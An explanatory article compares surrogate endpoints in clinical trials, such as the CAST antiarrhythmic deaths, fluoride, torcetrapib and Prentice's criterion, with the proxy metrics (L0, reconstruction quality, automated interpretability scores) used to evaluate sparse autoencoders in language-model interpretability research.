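# Surrogate endpoint failures in medicine and the proxy metrics used to judge sparse dictionaries

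## What are surrogate endpoints, and what are the proxy metrics for sparse dictionaries?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. For example, a trial of a new blood pressure drug usually measures blood pressure, although patients take the drug to avoid a stroke. Using a surrogate saves years of waiting, but doctors have also prescribed drugs that improved a surrogate and shortened patients' lives.

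Researchers who study the internals of language models have a similar problem. They train sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces a person might understand. Nobody can directly observe what these networks are meant to recover, so researchers also judge the results by markers. Whether a better score on those markers means a more useful autoencoder has to be tested.

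### Blood pressure in place of stroke

The 2016 *Glossary* from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". These are the true endpoints, which patients care about for their own sake, unlike a surrogate such as blood pressure.

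The FDA approved baxdrostat in 2026 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint, blood pressure. In *Baxdrostat Efficacy and Safety in Uncontrolled and Resistant Hypertension*, Flack, Azizi and colleagues (2025) gave 794 patients with stubborn high blood pressure either a placebo or one of two doses of the drug, which blocks production of the hormone aldosterone. After 12 weeks, the higher dose had lowered systolic pressure (the upper number of a reading) by 9.8 mmHg more than the placebo had. The FDA states in its *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) that no controlled trial has shown fewer strokes or heart attacks with baxdrostat. The agency relies instead on evidence from other blood pressure drugs, many of which have reduced strokes in randomised trials. Because these drugs work by different mechanisms, the fall in pressure itself probably accounts for most of the benefit.

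By contrast, the SHEP trial counted strokes. It is one of 18 trials gathered in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012). SHEP's investigators followed 4,736 patients for an average of 4.5 years and recorded 163 strokes in the control group and 106 in the treated group. At that control group's rate, a placebo group the size of baxdrostat's (264 people) would have about one stroke in 12 weeks, too few to show whether a drug prevents strokes. Because every patient provides a blood pressure reading but few have a stroke, Flack and colleagues could calculate that 720 patients would give them a 98% chance of detecting a 6 mmHg difference.

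Smaller and shorter trials are also cheaper. *The potential investment impact of improved access to accelerated approval*, which models drug development for rare diseases, estimates that a programme of two surrogate trials cuts the cost of reaching approval by 46%, and a programme of one cuts it by 62%. Drug makers often use surrogate endpoints. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, 45% of the new drugs that the agency approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on the basis of one.

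A marker can be a useful surrogate for one outcome but not for another. Lassere and colleagues estimated from their 18 trials that a drug must lower systolic pressure by about 7 mmHg more than its comparator before one can predict that it will reduce strokes. They found no such threshold for deaths from all causes. A correlation between marker and outcome across patients is also not enough to validate a surrogate. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) calls for evidence, in most cases from several randomised trials, that changing the marker changes the outcome. It cites the CAST trials, in which drugs that suppressed a known warning sign of sudden death raised mortality.

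### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each layer, as a long list of numbers called an activation. The individual entries, called neurons, are hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) identifies the obstacle as polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds in several unrelated contexts. A suspected cause is superposition, in which the model has more features than neurons and so assigns each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. "Feature" here means a concept or direction that the model itself uses.

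If that is right, an interpreter needs a list of more directions than the activation has dimensions, and a way to tell which few are present at a given token. The list is called a dictionary, and a sparse autoencoder learns it from unlabeled activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer model. Dictionaries have since grown, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained some with about 65,000 entries on Google's Gemma-2-2B for *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. Each learned unit is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not match a feature of the model.

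In its basic form, the autoencoder consists of two equations:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W_E$ and adds a bias $b_E$, then ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The resulting vector $h$ lists how strongly each latent fires, and most of its entries should be zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_D$ is one latent's direction. The decoder scales the direction of each active latent by its strength, sums the results, and adds a bias $b_D$ to get $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$.

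Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths of all the latents, multiplied by $\lambda$. The columns of $W_D$ have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the second term without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $h$ and lengthening the columns to match.

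The two terms conflict in a toy example where the activation has only two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and the dictionary has three directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, with biases of −4, −5 and −0.5, and the decoder's bias is zero.

- The encoder's multiplication gives 3, 4 and 5. Adding the biases gives −1, −1 and 4.5, and ReLU leaves $h = (0, 0, 4.5)$, so one latent is active.
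- The decoder returns $4.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6)$, which misses $x$ by 0.3 and 0.4. The squared error is $0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25$.
- With $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty is $0.2 \times 4.5 = 0.9$, and the loss comes to 1.15.

Another encoder could activate the first two latents instead, with $h = (3, 4, 0)$. It would reconstruct $x$ perfectly but incur a sparsity penalty of $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$. The loss is therefore lower with the single latent, even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong. If $\lambda$ is below 0.1, the loss is lower with the two latents. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and no known fact about the language model determines its value.

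The loss also has no term for meaning or usefulness. Researchers hope that sparse descriptions will be meaningful. They often are, but researchers have to check, and they use the proxy metrics to do so.

### The three proxy metrics

**L0** is the average number of latents active on a token. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes it as

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{|h_i| > \epsilon\}\Big]$$

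where the bracketed indicator is 1 if latent $i$ fires above a tiny threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 if it does not. In the toy case the first encoder has one active latent and its rival has two. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Training penalises the summed strengths instead of this count because a count moves in jumps and gives the optimiser no slope to follow, though some newer designs simply keep the $k$ strongest latents and switch off the rest. Most published work stays between 20 and 200 active latents per token.

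L0 means little by itself, since an autoencoder with every latent switched off scores a perfect zero. Researchers therefore read it together with **reconstruction quality**, which they measure in two main ways. Explained variance compares the leftover error with the original spread of the activations:

$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

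Here $j$ runs over the entries of the activation. If the errors vary a tenth as much as the activations, the score is 0.9. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out a weakness of this score, which is that it measures error only in the activation. A small error in a direction the model depends on can do more damage than a large one elsewhere.

The other measure, loss recovered, addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the model. The experimenter runs the language model three times: untouched, with the reconstruction in place of the real activation, and with the activation set to zero. Each run yields a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model predicts the next token well. Then

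$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

with $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the untouched model, $H^*$ for the reconstruction and $H_0$ for the zeroed activation. Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10. The score is $(2.4 - 10)/(2.0 - 10) = 0.95$. That looks nearly perfect, yet the model's loss has risen by a fifth. Zeroing an activation can wreck a model so thoroughly that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it, and differences in the second decimal place may matter.

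Either measure is easy to maximize if the dictionary doesn't have to be sparse. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues ran principal component analysis, a much older technique. It reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions in the activation. Designers of new autoencoders therefore plot reconstruction against L0 and claim progress when their curve lies above the previous one.

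The **automated interpretability score** is an attempt to measure whether a person could understand the latents, with language models doing the reading. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, it goes like this:

1. The experimenter runs about two million tokens of text through the model and picks 1,000 latents that fire at least sometimes.
2. For each latent, the program collects passages where it fires most strongly, along with others drawn in proportion to how strongly it fires, and highlights the tokens responsible.
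3. A language model (GPT-4o mini) reads these passages and writes a short description of what sets the latent off.
4. The program assembles a shuffled test set of 14 further passages without highlights. Two are among the latent's strongest, two come from the proportional draw, and ten are random.
5. A language model acting as judge gets the description and the 14 passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent.

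The score is the share of correct predictions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give a formula for it that amounts to

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{number of passages } m \text{ with } \hat{y}_m = y_m}{M}$$

where $M$ is the size of the test set, $y_m$ records whether the latent fired on passage $m$, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's guess. A dictionary's score is the average over the sampled latents.

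A judge that answered "no" to all 14 passages would get the ten random ones right, and so score 71%, provided the latent stayed silent on them. The useful part of the scale is therefore much narrower than zero to one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a mean of 0.839 for a widely used dictionary, a little under 12 correct out of 14. The score concerns only when a latent fires, and doesn't measure how turning the latent up would change the model's output.

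### What the proxies stand in for

In medicine, researchers can measure a true endpoint such as stroke directly, but they need many patients and years to do it. They can't check a sparse dictionary against the features a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of those features. Chanin gives this as the reason the field depends on proxies.

Researchers can test whether a dictionary is useful for a task, and treat success at that task as the true endpoint. The three main candidates are probing, steering and unlearning. Probing means training a simple classifier on the latents to detect a property of a text, such as whether a review is positive. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, to push the output towards a concept. Unlearning means suppressing the latents tied to a subject, such as dangerous biology, so that the model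 can no longer answer questions about it but keeps its other abilities.

Automated interpretability scoring and probing are fast enough that time is a poor reason to skip them. On a single graphics card, Karvonen and colleagues needed about nine minutes per dictionary for the interpretability score and three for their probing test, after 15 minutes of one-off setup. A better reason is that, unlike a stroke, these measures are open to dispute as outcomes that matter in themselves. Karvonen and colleagues call their probing test diagnostic rather than practical, and Chanin counts probing scores as another proxy for features that nobody can observe directly.

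### Ranking dictionaries and beating other methods

Two questions about these metrics are easy to confuse. The first is whether dictionaries that score better on a metric also do better at the task. The second is whether dictionaries do the task better than simpler methods.

Suppose three dictionaries have interpretability scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and probes built on them classify 70%, 75% and 80% of texts correctly. The score ranks the dictionaries correctly, but if an ordinary classifier trained directly on the model's activations gets 90% right, someone who only wants to classify texts has no reason to use any of them. Alternatively, all three might beat the ordinary classifier while the score puts them in a random order, in which case it makes sense to use a dictionary and ignore the score. Similarly, in medicine, whether blood pressure identifies the better of two drugs is a separate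 question from whether either drug beats a low-salt diet.

Wang and colleagues trained 90 sparse autoencoders and checked whether those with higher interpretability scores also steer better, which tests whether the scores identify the better dictionaries. Whether sparse autoencoders outperform other methods is a separate question. Chanin remarks that recent work has cast doubt on them compared with supervised baselines, which are methods trained on labelled examples. Karvonen and colleagues address both questions. They report that baseline methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks, but they keep those tasks in the suite for coverage. Such tasks can still distinguish better dictionaries from worse ones, even when every dictionary scores below the baseline.

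## How did surrogate endpoints mislead medicine?

In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Many patients never feel these beats, but survivors with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that earlier studies had linked frequent extra beats to a higher risk of death regardless of how well the heart pumped. Sudden death usually comes from a chaotic rhythm in the same chambers, so it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the extra beats would prevent deaths.

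Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a 1983 systematic review of the trials found no evidence that anti-arrhythmic drugs reduced death rates. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had started a pilot study of four drugs in 1982, but with 500 patients it was too small to measure an effect on deaths, according to Veeva's trial register entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

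Two new drugs for arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) went on sale in the United States, flecainide in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also widely prescribed them for harmless extra beats. Maloney complains that advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' tendency to cause arrhythmias. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

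### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The institute then ran a trial large enough to measure the drugs' effect on deaths, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). It enrolled people with a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, at least six extra beats an hour, and mild symptoms or none. It tested encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine.

Patients first went through a run-in, in which their doctors openly tried the drugs at different doses and used a portable recorder to check whether the extra beats were suppressed. 2 Minute Medicine, a digest of medical studies, gives the required suppression as 80 to 90%. *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators' first publication of results, states that 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989 (75%) passed. The investigators then randomly assigned each of these patients to either the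 drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

This design favoured the drugs. Everyone in the treated group had already responded to the drug they got, so if suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have saved theirs. Patients who reacted badly in the first days could drop out before the comparison began.

In the run-in phases of CAST and its successor, 1,778 patients had extra beats that were easy to suppress and 1,173 had beats that were hard to suppress. The first group had about 40% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, and about a third fewer after the investigators adjusted for differences such as heart function and earlier heart attacks. Without a placebo group, a doctor who compared patients whose beats disappeared on a drug with patients whose beats persisted would have seen the responders live longer, and might well have credited the drug.

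In April 1989 the trial's safety board looked at the interim data and, to its surprise, found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The institute stopped that part of the trial. The final report, in 1991, has slightly higher counts:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
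|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Death was therefore 2.4 times as common on the drugs, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. Later accounts often give other ratios because they mix the preliminary and final reports. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, for example, gives the final patient numbers with the preliminary risk ratios.

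Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice. A doctor with 50 such patients would have seen about four deaths in ten months instead of two, and some deaths are expected among heart attack survivors. There were also few other warning signs, because fainting, new heart failure, further heart attacks and nonlethal arrhythmias were about equally common in the two groups. The investigators did not know why the drugs killed people.

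### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The early data on moricizine showed no significant excess of deaths, so the investigators continued testing that drug alone in CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol. They looked for patients at higher risk, with weaker hearts and a heart attack within the past 90 days, and allowed a higher dose. They also added a placebo to the early phase, when doctors were still adjusting the dose.

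That last change mattered most. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. In the original trial, everyone took an active drug during the run-in, so there would have been no comparison group for such early deaths.

Patients who continued into the long-term phase did no better on moricizine than on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The investigators stopped this trial early too, because of the deaths in the first two weeks and because they estimated the chance of ever showing a survival benefit at below 8%.

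### How many people did the drugs kill?

Testing Treatments repeats an estimate that these drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States at the peak of their use. Such a number could come from applying the extra risk found in CAST to everyone on the drugs. For the 200,000 people taking encainide or flecainide, that gives about 9,700 extra deaths in ten months. But many of those people had other conditions, and CAST didn't measure the risk for them.

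Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked in national statistics for excess deaths from the two drugs. Deaths from coronary disease fell from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, before either drug was on sale, to 110 in 1988, when sales peaked, and 103 in 1990, after sales had fallen 75%. The decline was linear, and they concluded that an excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have shown up as a departure from that line.

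It is a useful check on the bigger claims, but it doesn't show that suppressing extra beats was safe. Sales of the broader class of antiarrhythmic drugs did not grow when encainide and flecainide arrived, so the two probably replaced older drugs. If those older drugs were just as dangerous, the switch would not have changed the national death rate. The national toll is therefore unknown, although the excess deaths in CAST are well established.

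### Fluoride, torcetrapib and bevacizumab

CAST is the most famous failure of a surrogate, but others went wrong in different ways.

Sodium fluoride makes bone denser, and people with denser bones generally have fewer fractures. Doctors had prescribed it for osteoporosis for decades when researchers ran a four-year trial in 202 postmenopausal women who already had spinal fractures. Half took 75 mg of fluoride a day and half took a placebo, and all of them took calcium. Relative to the placebo group, the fluoride group's bone density rose 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But the fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. In other bones, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24, a much larger difference than chance would likely produce.

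Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994), in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*, reanalysed these data, grouping the women's years in the trial by spine density. As density rose from 0.6 to 1.2 grams per square centimetre, the yearly number of spinal fractures per 100 women fell to 24, but at 1.6 grams it was 52. Higher density went with fewer fractures only up to a point, and fluoride pushed some women past it. Riggs and colleagues thought that a lower dose might still prevent some spinal fractures.

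Later evidence gives little support to fluoride at the usual doses. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* pools 11 trials with 1,429 participants. After four years, spine density was 16% higher with fluoride, but the rate of spinal fractures was about the same and the risk of other fractures was 85% higher.

Torcetrapib was a more expensive disappointment. It raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, higher levels of which are associated with fewer heart attacks. A doctor told MDedge, a medical news site, that this class of drugs held the most promise of all those that raise HDL. Pfizer, its maker, tested it in 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, the torcetrapib group's HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. The trial would have been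 a success if cholesterol had been its endpoint.

Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, when 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on atorvastatin alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). NEJM Journal Watch notes that median follow-up was 550 days, while the planned average was 4.5 years. In the full analysis, torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58% and the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 25%. It also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg, so one established surrogate worsened while the two cholesterol measures improved. The investigators could not tell whether the harm came from a side effect specific to torcetrapib or from how the whole drug class works.

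A surrogate can also mislead when the drug does not shorten lives. Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer on this measure because the drug delayed tumour growth. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the US think tank Institute for Progress, recounts that the approval ended after confirmatory studies found no effect on how long patients lived.

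The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. According to the Institute for Progress, several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* adds that the FDA's own statistical reviewers had found no association between changes in amyloid and patients' outcomes in the drug's main trials. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned in protest, and the drug has since left the market.

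A surrogate endpoint can also lead doctors to reject a treatment that works. In *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, DeMets lists a trial of strict blood sugar control in diabetes. Patients under strict control developed more microaneurysms, which are small bulges in the blood vessels, but did better in the long run.

### Surrogates that worked

Blood pressure has the best record as a surrogate endpoint. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial reports, cites a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered systolic pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and major cardiovascular events. Deaths from all causes also fell in proportion, although the statistical evidence for that is weaker. Lassere and colleagues had found no usable threshold for deaths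 from all causes in their 18 trials, which may have been too few.

Statins lower LDL cholesterol, and in large randomised trials they have also prevented heart attacks and saved lives. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter in patients who were already taking a statin, but more of them died. The success of statins therefore supports using LDL to judge statins and drugs that act like them, but it is much weaker evidence for using LDL to judge a drug with a new mechanism. DeMets goes further and concludes that success with one drug doesn't guarantee success even with the next drug in the same class.

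Regulators approved the first HIV drugs because they raised the number of a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. No study had yet shown that this prevented AIDS or death. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?*, from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, defends the decision because patients had no alternative and the disease moved fast. The cell count was an unreliable surrogate, and DeMets's examples of surrogate failure include a trial in which it rose with no effect on AIDS. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has been much more reliable. Drug combinations that suppress the virus also keep patients alive, and regulators now approve new HIV drugs based on viral load.

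Bone density, which was misleading for fluoride, has also regained credibility as a surrogate endpoint. On 19 December 2025 the FDA qualified it for use in osteoporosis trials, after a project that pooled data from many earlier trials. It evidently predicts fractures well enough across the other treatments.

### How strong is the evidence for accepted surrogates?

FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* describes two grades of surrogate under US law. A marker "known to predict" benefit can support a traditional approval, while one only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support an accelerated approval. After an accelerated approval, the company must normally run another trial to confirm the benefit. The table lists more than 200 markers but does not give the evidence for any of them.

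Joshua Wallach, an epidemiologist at Emory University, and his colleagues looked for that evidence in a 2024 review, summarised in Jordan (2024), *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*. They took 37 markers from the table, all for chronic diseases other than cancer, and searched for meta-analyses of trials that related a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on any outcome patients care about. They found none for 22 of the 37 markers.

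The other 15 markers had 54 meta-analyses between them, covering 109 marker-outcome pairs. Craven (2024), in *Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses*, reports that 59 of these pairs had a coefficient of determination (R²), the share of variation in a treatment's effect on the outcome explained by its effect on the marker. Only 10 of the 59 qualified as high-strength evidence. The Institute for Progress counted 3 of the 15 markers as having consistently strong associations.

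A marker can be good even if no meta-analysis supports it. FDA officials have said that they also consider biological mechanisms and the agency's own analyses of trial data, much of which outsiders can't see. Joseph Ross, the review's senior author, accepts that some markers on the list are strong, such as a standard breathing test for chronic lung disease, but says the FDA should publish any better evidence it has for the rest. That seems fair, particularly for traditional approvals, where the marker is supposed to have been validated already.

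Surrogates seem just as unreliable in cancer. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs, only one of which found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a paper on prostate cancer, cites another review, in which just 14% of cancer approvals based on surrogates later led to a demonstrated gain in survival. The other 86% can include drugs whose effect on survival nobody has established, so that figure is not a failure rate.

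Even within a single type of cancer, some surrogates predict survival better than others. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviews 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer, based on meta-analyses published up to July 2024. Only disease-free survival, the time a patient remains free of cancer after treatment, had consistently good evidence, with a median R² of 0.92. Progression-free survival was a low-quality surrogate once the cancer had spread. The Institute for Progress, by contrast, calls progression-free survival "highly predictive" in advanced colorectal cancer and cites it as a surrogate that works. The review is the better guide because it used a systematic search and scoring.

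Reliance on surrogates has grown. AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* reports that 48% of drug approvals used them in 1995–97 and 60% in 2015–17. The figure for cancer drugs in 2020 was 94%.

### The case for using more surrogates

The Institute for Progress knows about most of these failures and still wants more surrogates, provided they are better. It argues that an extra year of trial time can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the patent keeps running. Companies therefore avoid diseases in which patients live a long time, since a trial measuring survival would take too long.

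The essay cites a 2015 study of investment in cancer research to support this. The FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. Blood cancers and solid tumours differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone proves little. But the study also estimated that cutting a year from the time to market raises research spending by 7 to 23%. If that is right, refusing a good surrogate also harms patients, because some drugs that would have helped them are never developed.

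How much time surrogates save is disputed. The prostate cancer paper cites an analysis that found they save relatively little, and it argues that cancer trials should measure survival, quality of life or both.

There is more agreement about old surrogates that nobody re-examines. The Federation of American Scientists wants the FDA to publish the evidence for each marker, review it every year and drop markers that fail. It also wants public money for the studies, because a company whose drug is already on sale has little reason to find out whether its marker was misleading. The Institute for Progress objects that the FDA is strictest with new markers and most lenient with old ones. Its main example is bone density. The project to qualify that marker began in 2013 and took more than a decade, even though others had already run the necessary trials.

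## Why can a marker that predicts an outcome misjudge a treatment?

Fleming and DeMets (1996) argue in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* that a correlate of an outcome is not necessarily a surrogate for it. A marker can predict an outcome simply because the same patients tend to have both. Extra heartbeats predicted death among heart attack survivors, and encainide and flecainide suppressed them, but that didn't show the drugs would save lives.

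### Four causal patterns of failure

Fleming and DeMets diagrammed the paths from a disease to an outcome and the places where a treatment can act. A marker is most reliable when there is only one path, the marker lies on it, and the treatment works only through the marker. They described four ways to depart from this ideal, and *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) later gave examples.

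The marker may predict the outcome without helping to cause it. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. But the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the loss of cells and the infection of the baby. Interleukin-2 raises the cell count, but Fleming and Powers infer from the biology, without citing a trial, that taking it late in pregnancy would not lower the baby's risk. They make a similar point about prostate cancer, in which the growing tumour causes both the rise in PSA, a blood marker, and death from the disease.

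A disease can also lead to the outcome by several paths, and then a treatment that acts only on the marker's path looks better than it is. A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines with a control. SmithKline Beecham's vaccine produced the stronger antibody response to two of the bacterium's proteins but prevented only 58% of cases, while Aventis Pasteur's prevented 85%. Fleming and Powers think the most likely reason is that the Aventis vaccine also provoked immunity to other parts of the bacterium, which the two antibody tests didn't measure.

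A marker understates a treatment's benefit when the treatment works through a pathway that doesn't affect the marker. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which immune cells fail to kill certain germs, interferon-gamma cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing in laboratory tests. The investigators had seriously considered using those tests as the main endpoint to make the trial smaller and shorter. Had they done so, they would have concluded that the drug was useless. Markers may also understate the benefit of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release the immune system's brakes. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* discusses a review of 24 trials of these drugs, in which the correlation with the effect on survival was only 0.57 for the effect on tumour shrinkage and 0.42 for the effect on progression-free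 survival. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, who wrote the paper, suspect that both markers miss benefits that arrive later.

Lastly, a treatment can have effects outside the disease process. Torcetrapib improved cholesterol but raised blood pressure, and Fleming and Powers suggest it did so by disturbing a hormone system unrelated to cholesterol. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* identifies 17 blood proteins that torcetrapib altered in its main trial and through which it may have caused harm. Fleming and Powers also place encainide and flecainide in this group, though the evidence is less direct. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but more patients died, so some other effect probably caused the additional deaths.

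Even a marker on the causal path to the outcome can mislead if nobody knows how large or how early the change has to be. Reteplase and alteplase both dissolve the clot that causes a heart attack. In a small trial, reteplase had restored full blood flow in 60% of patients after 90 minutes, and alteplase in 45%. Yet in a trial of 15,000 patients, 30-day mortality was practically the same, at 7.43% on reteplase and 7.22% on alteplase. Researchers then went back to the small trial and saw that alteplase had been ahead at 30 minutes, by 39% to 27%.

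### The surrogate paradox in numbers

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a marker that goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. It takes only simple arithmetic to produce one. Suppose that 2% of heart patients with few extra beats die each year, and 6% of those with many. Without treatment, 80% of patients have many, so yearly mortality is

$$0.8 \times 6\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 5.2\%$$

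A new drug cuts the share with many extra beats to 20%. Anyone who relied on the marker would predict

$$0.2 \times 6\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 2.8\%$$

Now suppose that the drug itself also kills 5 patients in every 100 each year, whatever their heartbeat. True mortality is then 7.8%.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Share with many extra beats | 80% | 20% |
| Yearly deaths, few extra beats | 2% | 7% |
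| Yearly deaths, many extra beats | 6% | 11% |
| Yearly deaths, all patients | 5.2% | 7.8% |

The marker still predicts death. In both columns, patients with many extra beats die more often than patients with few, by the same 4 points. As with the real drugs, comparing treated patients only with each other would not reveal the danger. To see it, we have to compare the two columns, which requires counting deaths in an untreated group. The drug would do more good than harm only if it added less than 2.4 points to the risk of death.

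The Normal Hematocrit trial, which Fleming and Powers describe, compared a standard dose of Epogen, an anaemia drug, with a high dose in 1,233 patients with kidney failure. Patients with a higher hematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells) died less often. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also raised the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, partly because it made clots more likely.

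### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice had proposed a way to exclude such cases. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, reserved the word "surrogate" for a marker that gives a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint at all. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true endpoint, the definition is

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

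where $f$ stands for a probability distribution. In words, the treatment leaves the marker unchanged if and only if it leaves the outcome unchanged. To check this, researchers mainly rely on a condition now known as Prentice's criterion:

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

The outcome must be independent of the treatment given the surrogate marker, so once a doctor knows a patient's marker level, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. The invented drug fails this test, because among patients with few extra heartbeats, 2% die without it and 7% die with it. The marker must also carry some information about the outcome, which means $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$, where $T$ is the outcome and $S$ is the marker.

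The criterion is hard to establish because it requires evidence that something is absent. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) illustrates this with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients who were losing their sight. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. Patients with the early loss had about 19 times the odds of the later loss.

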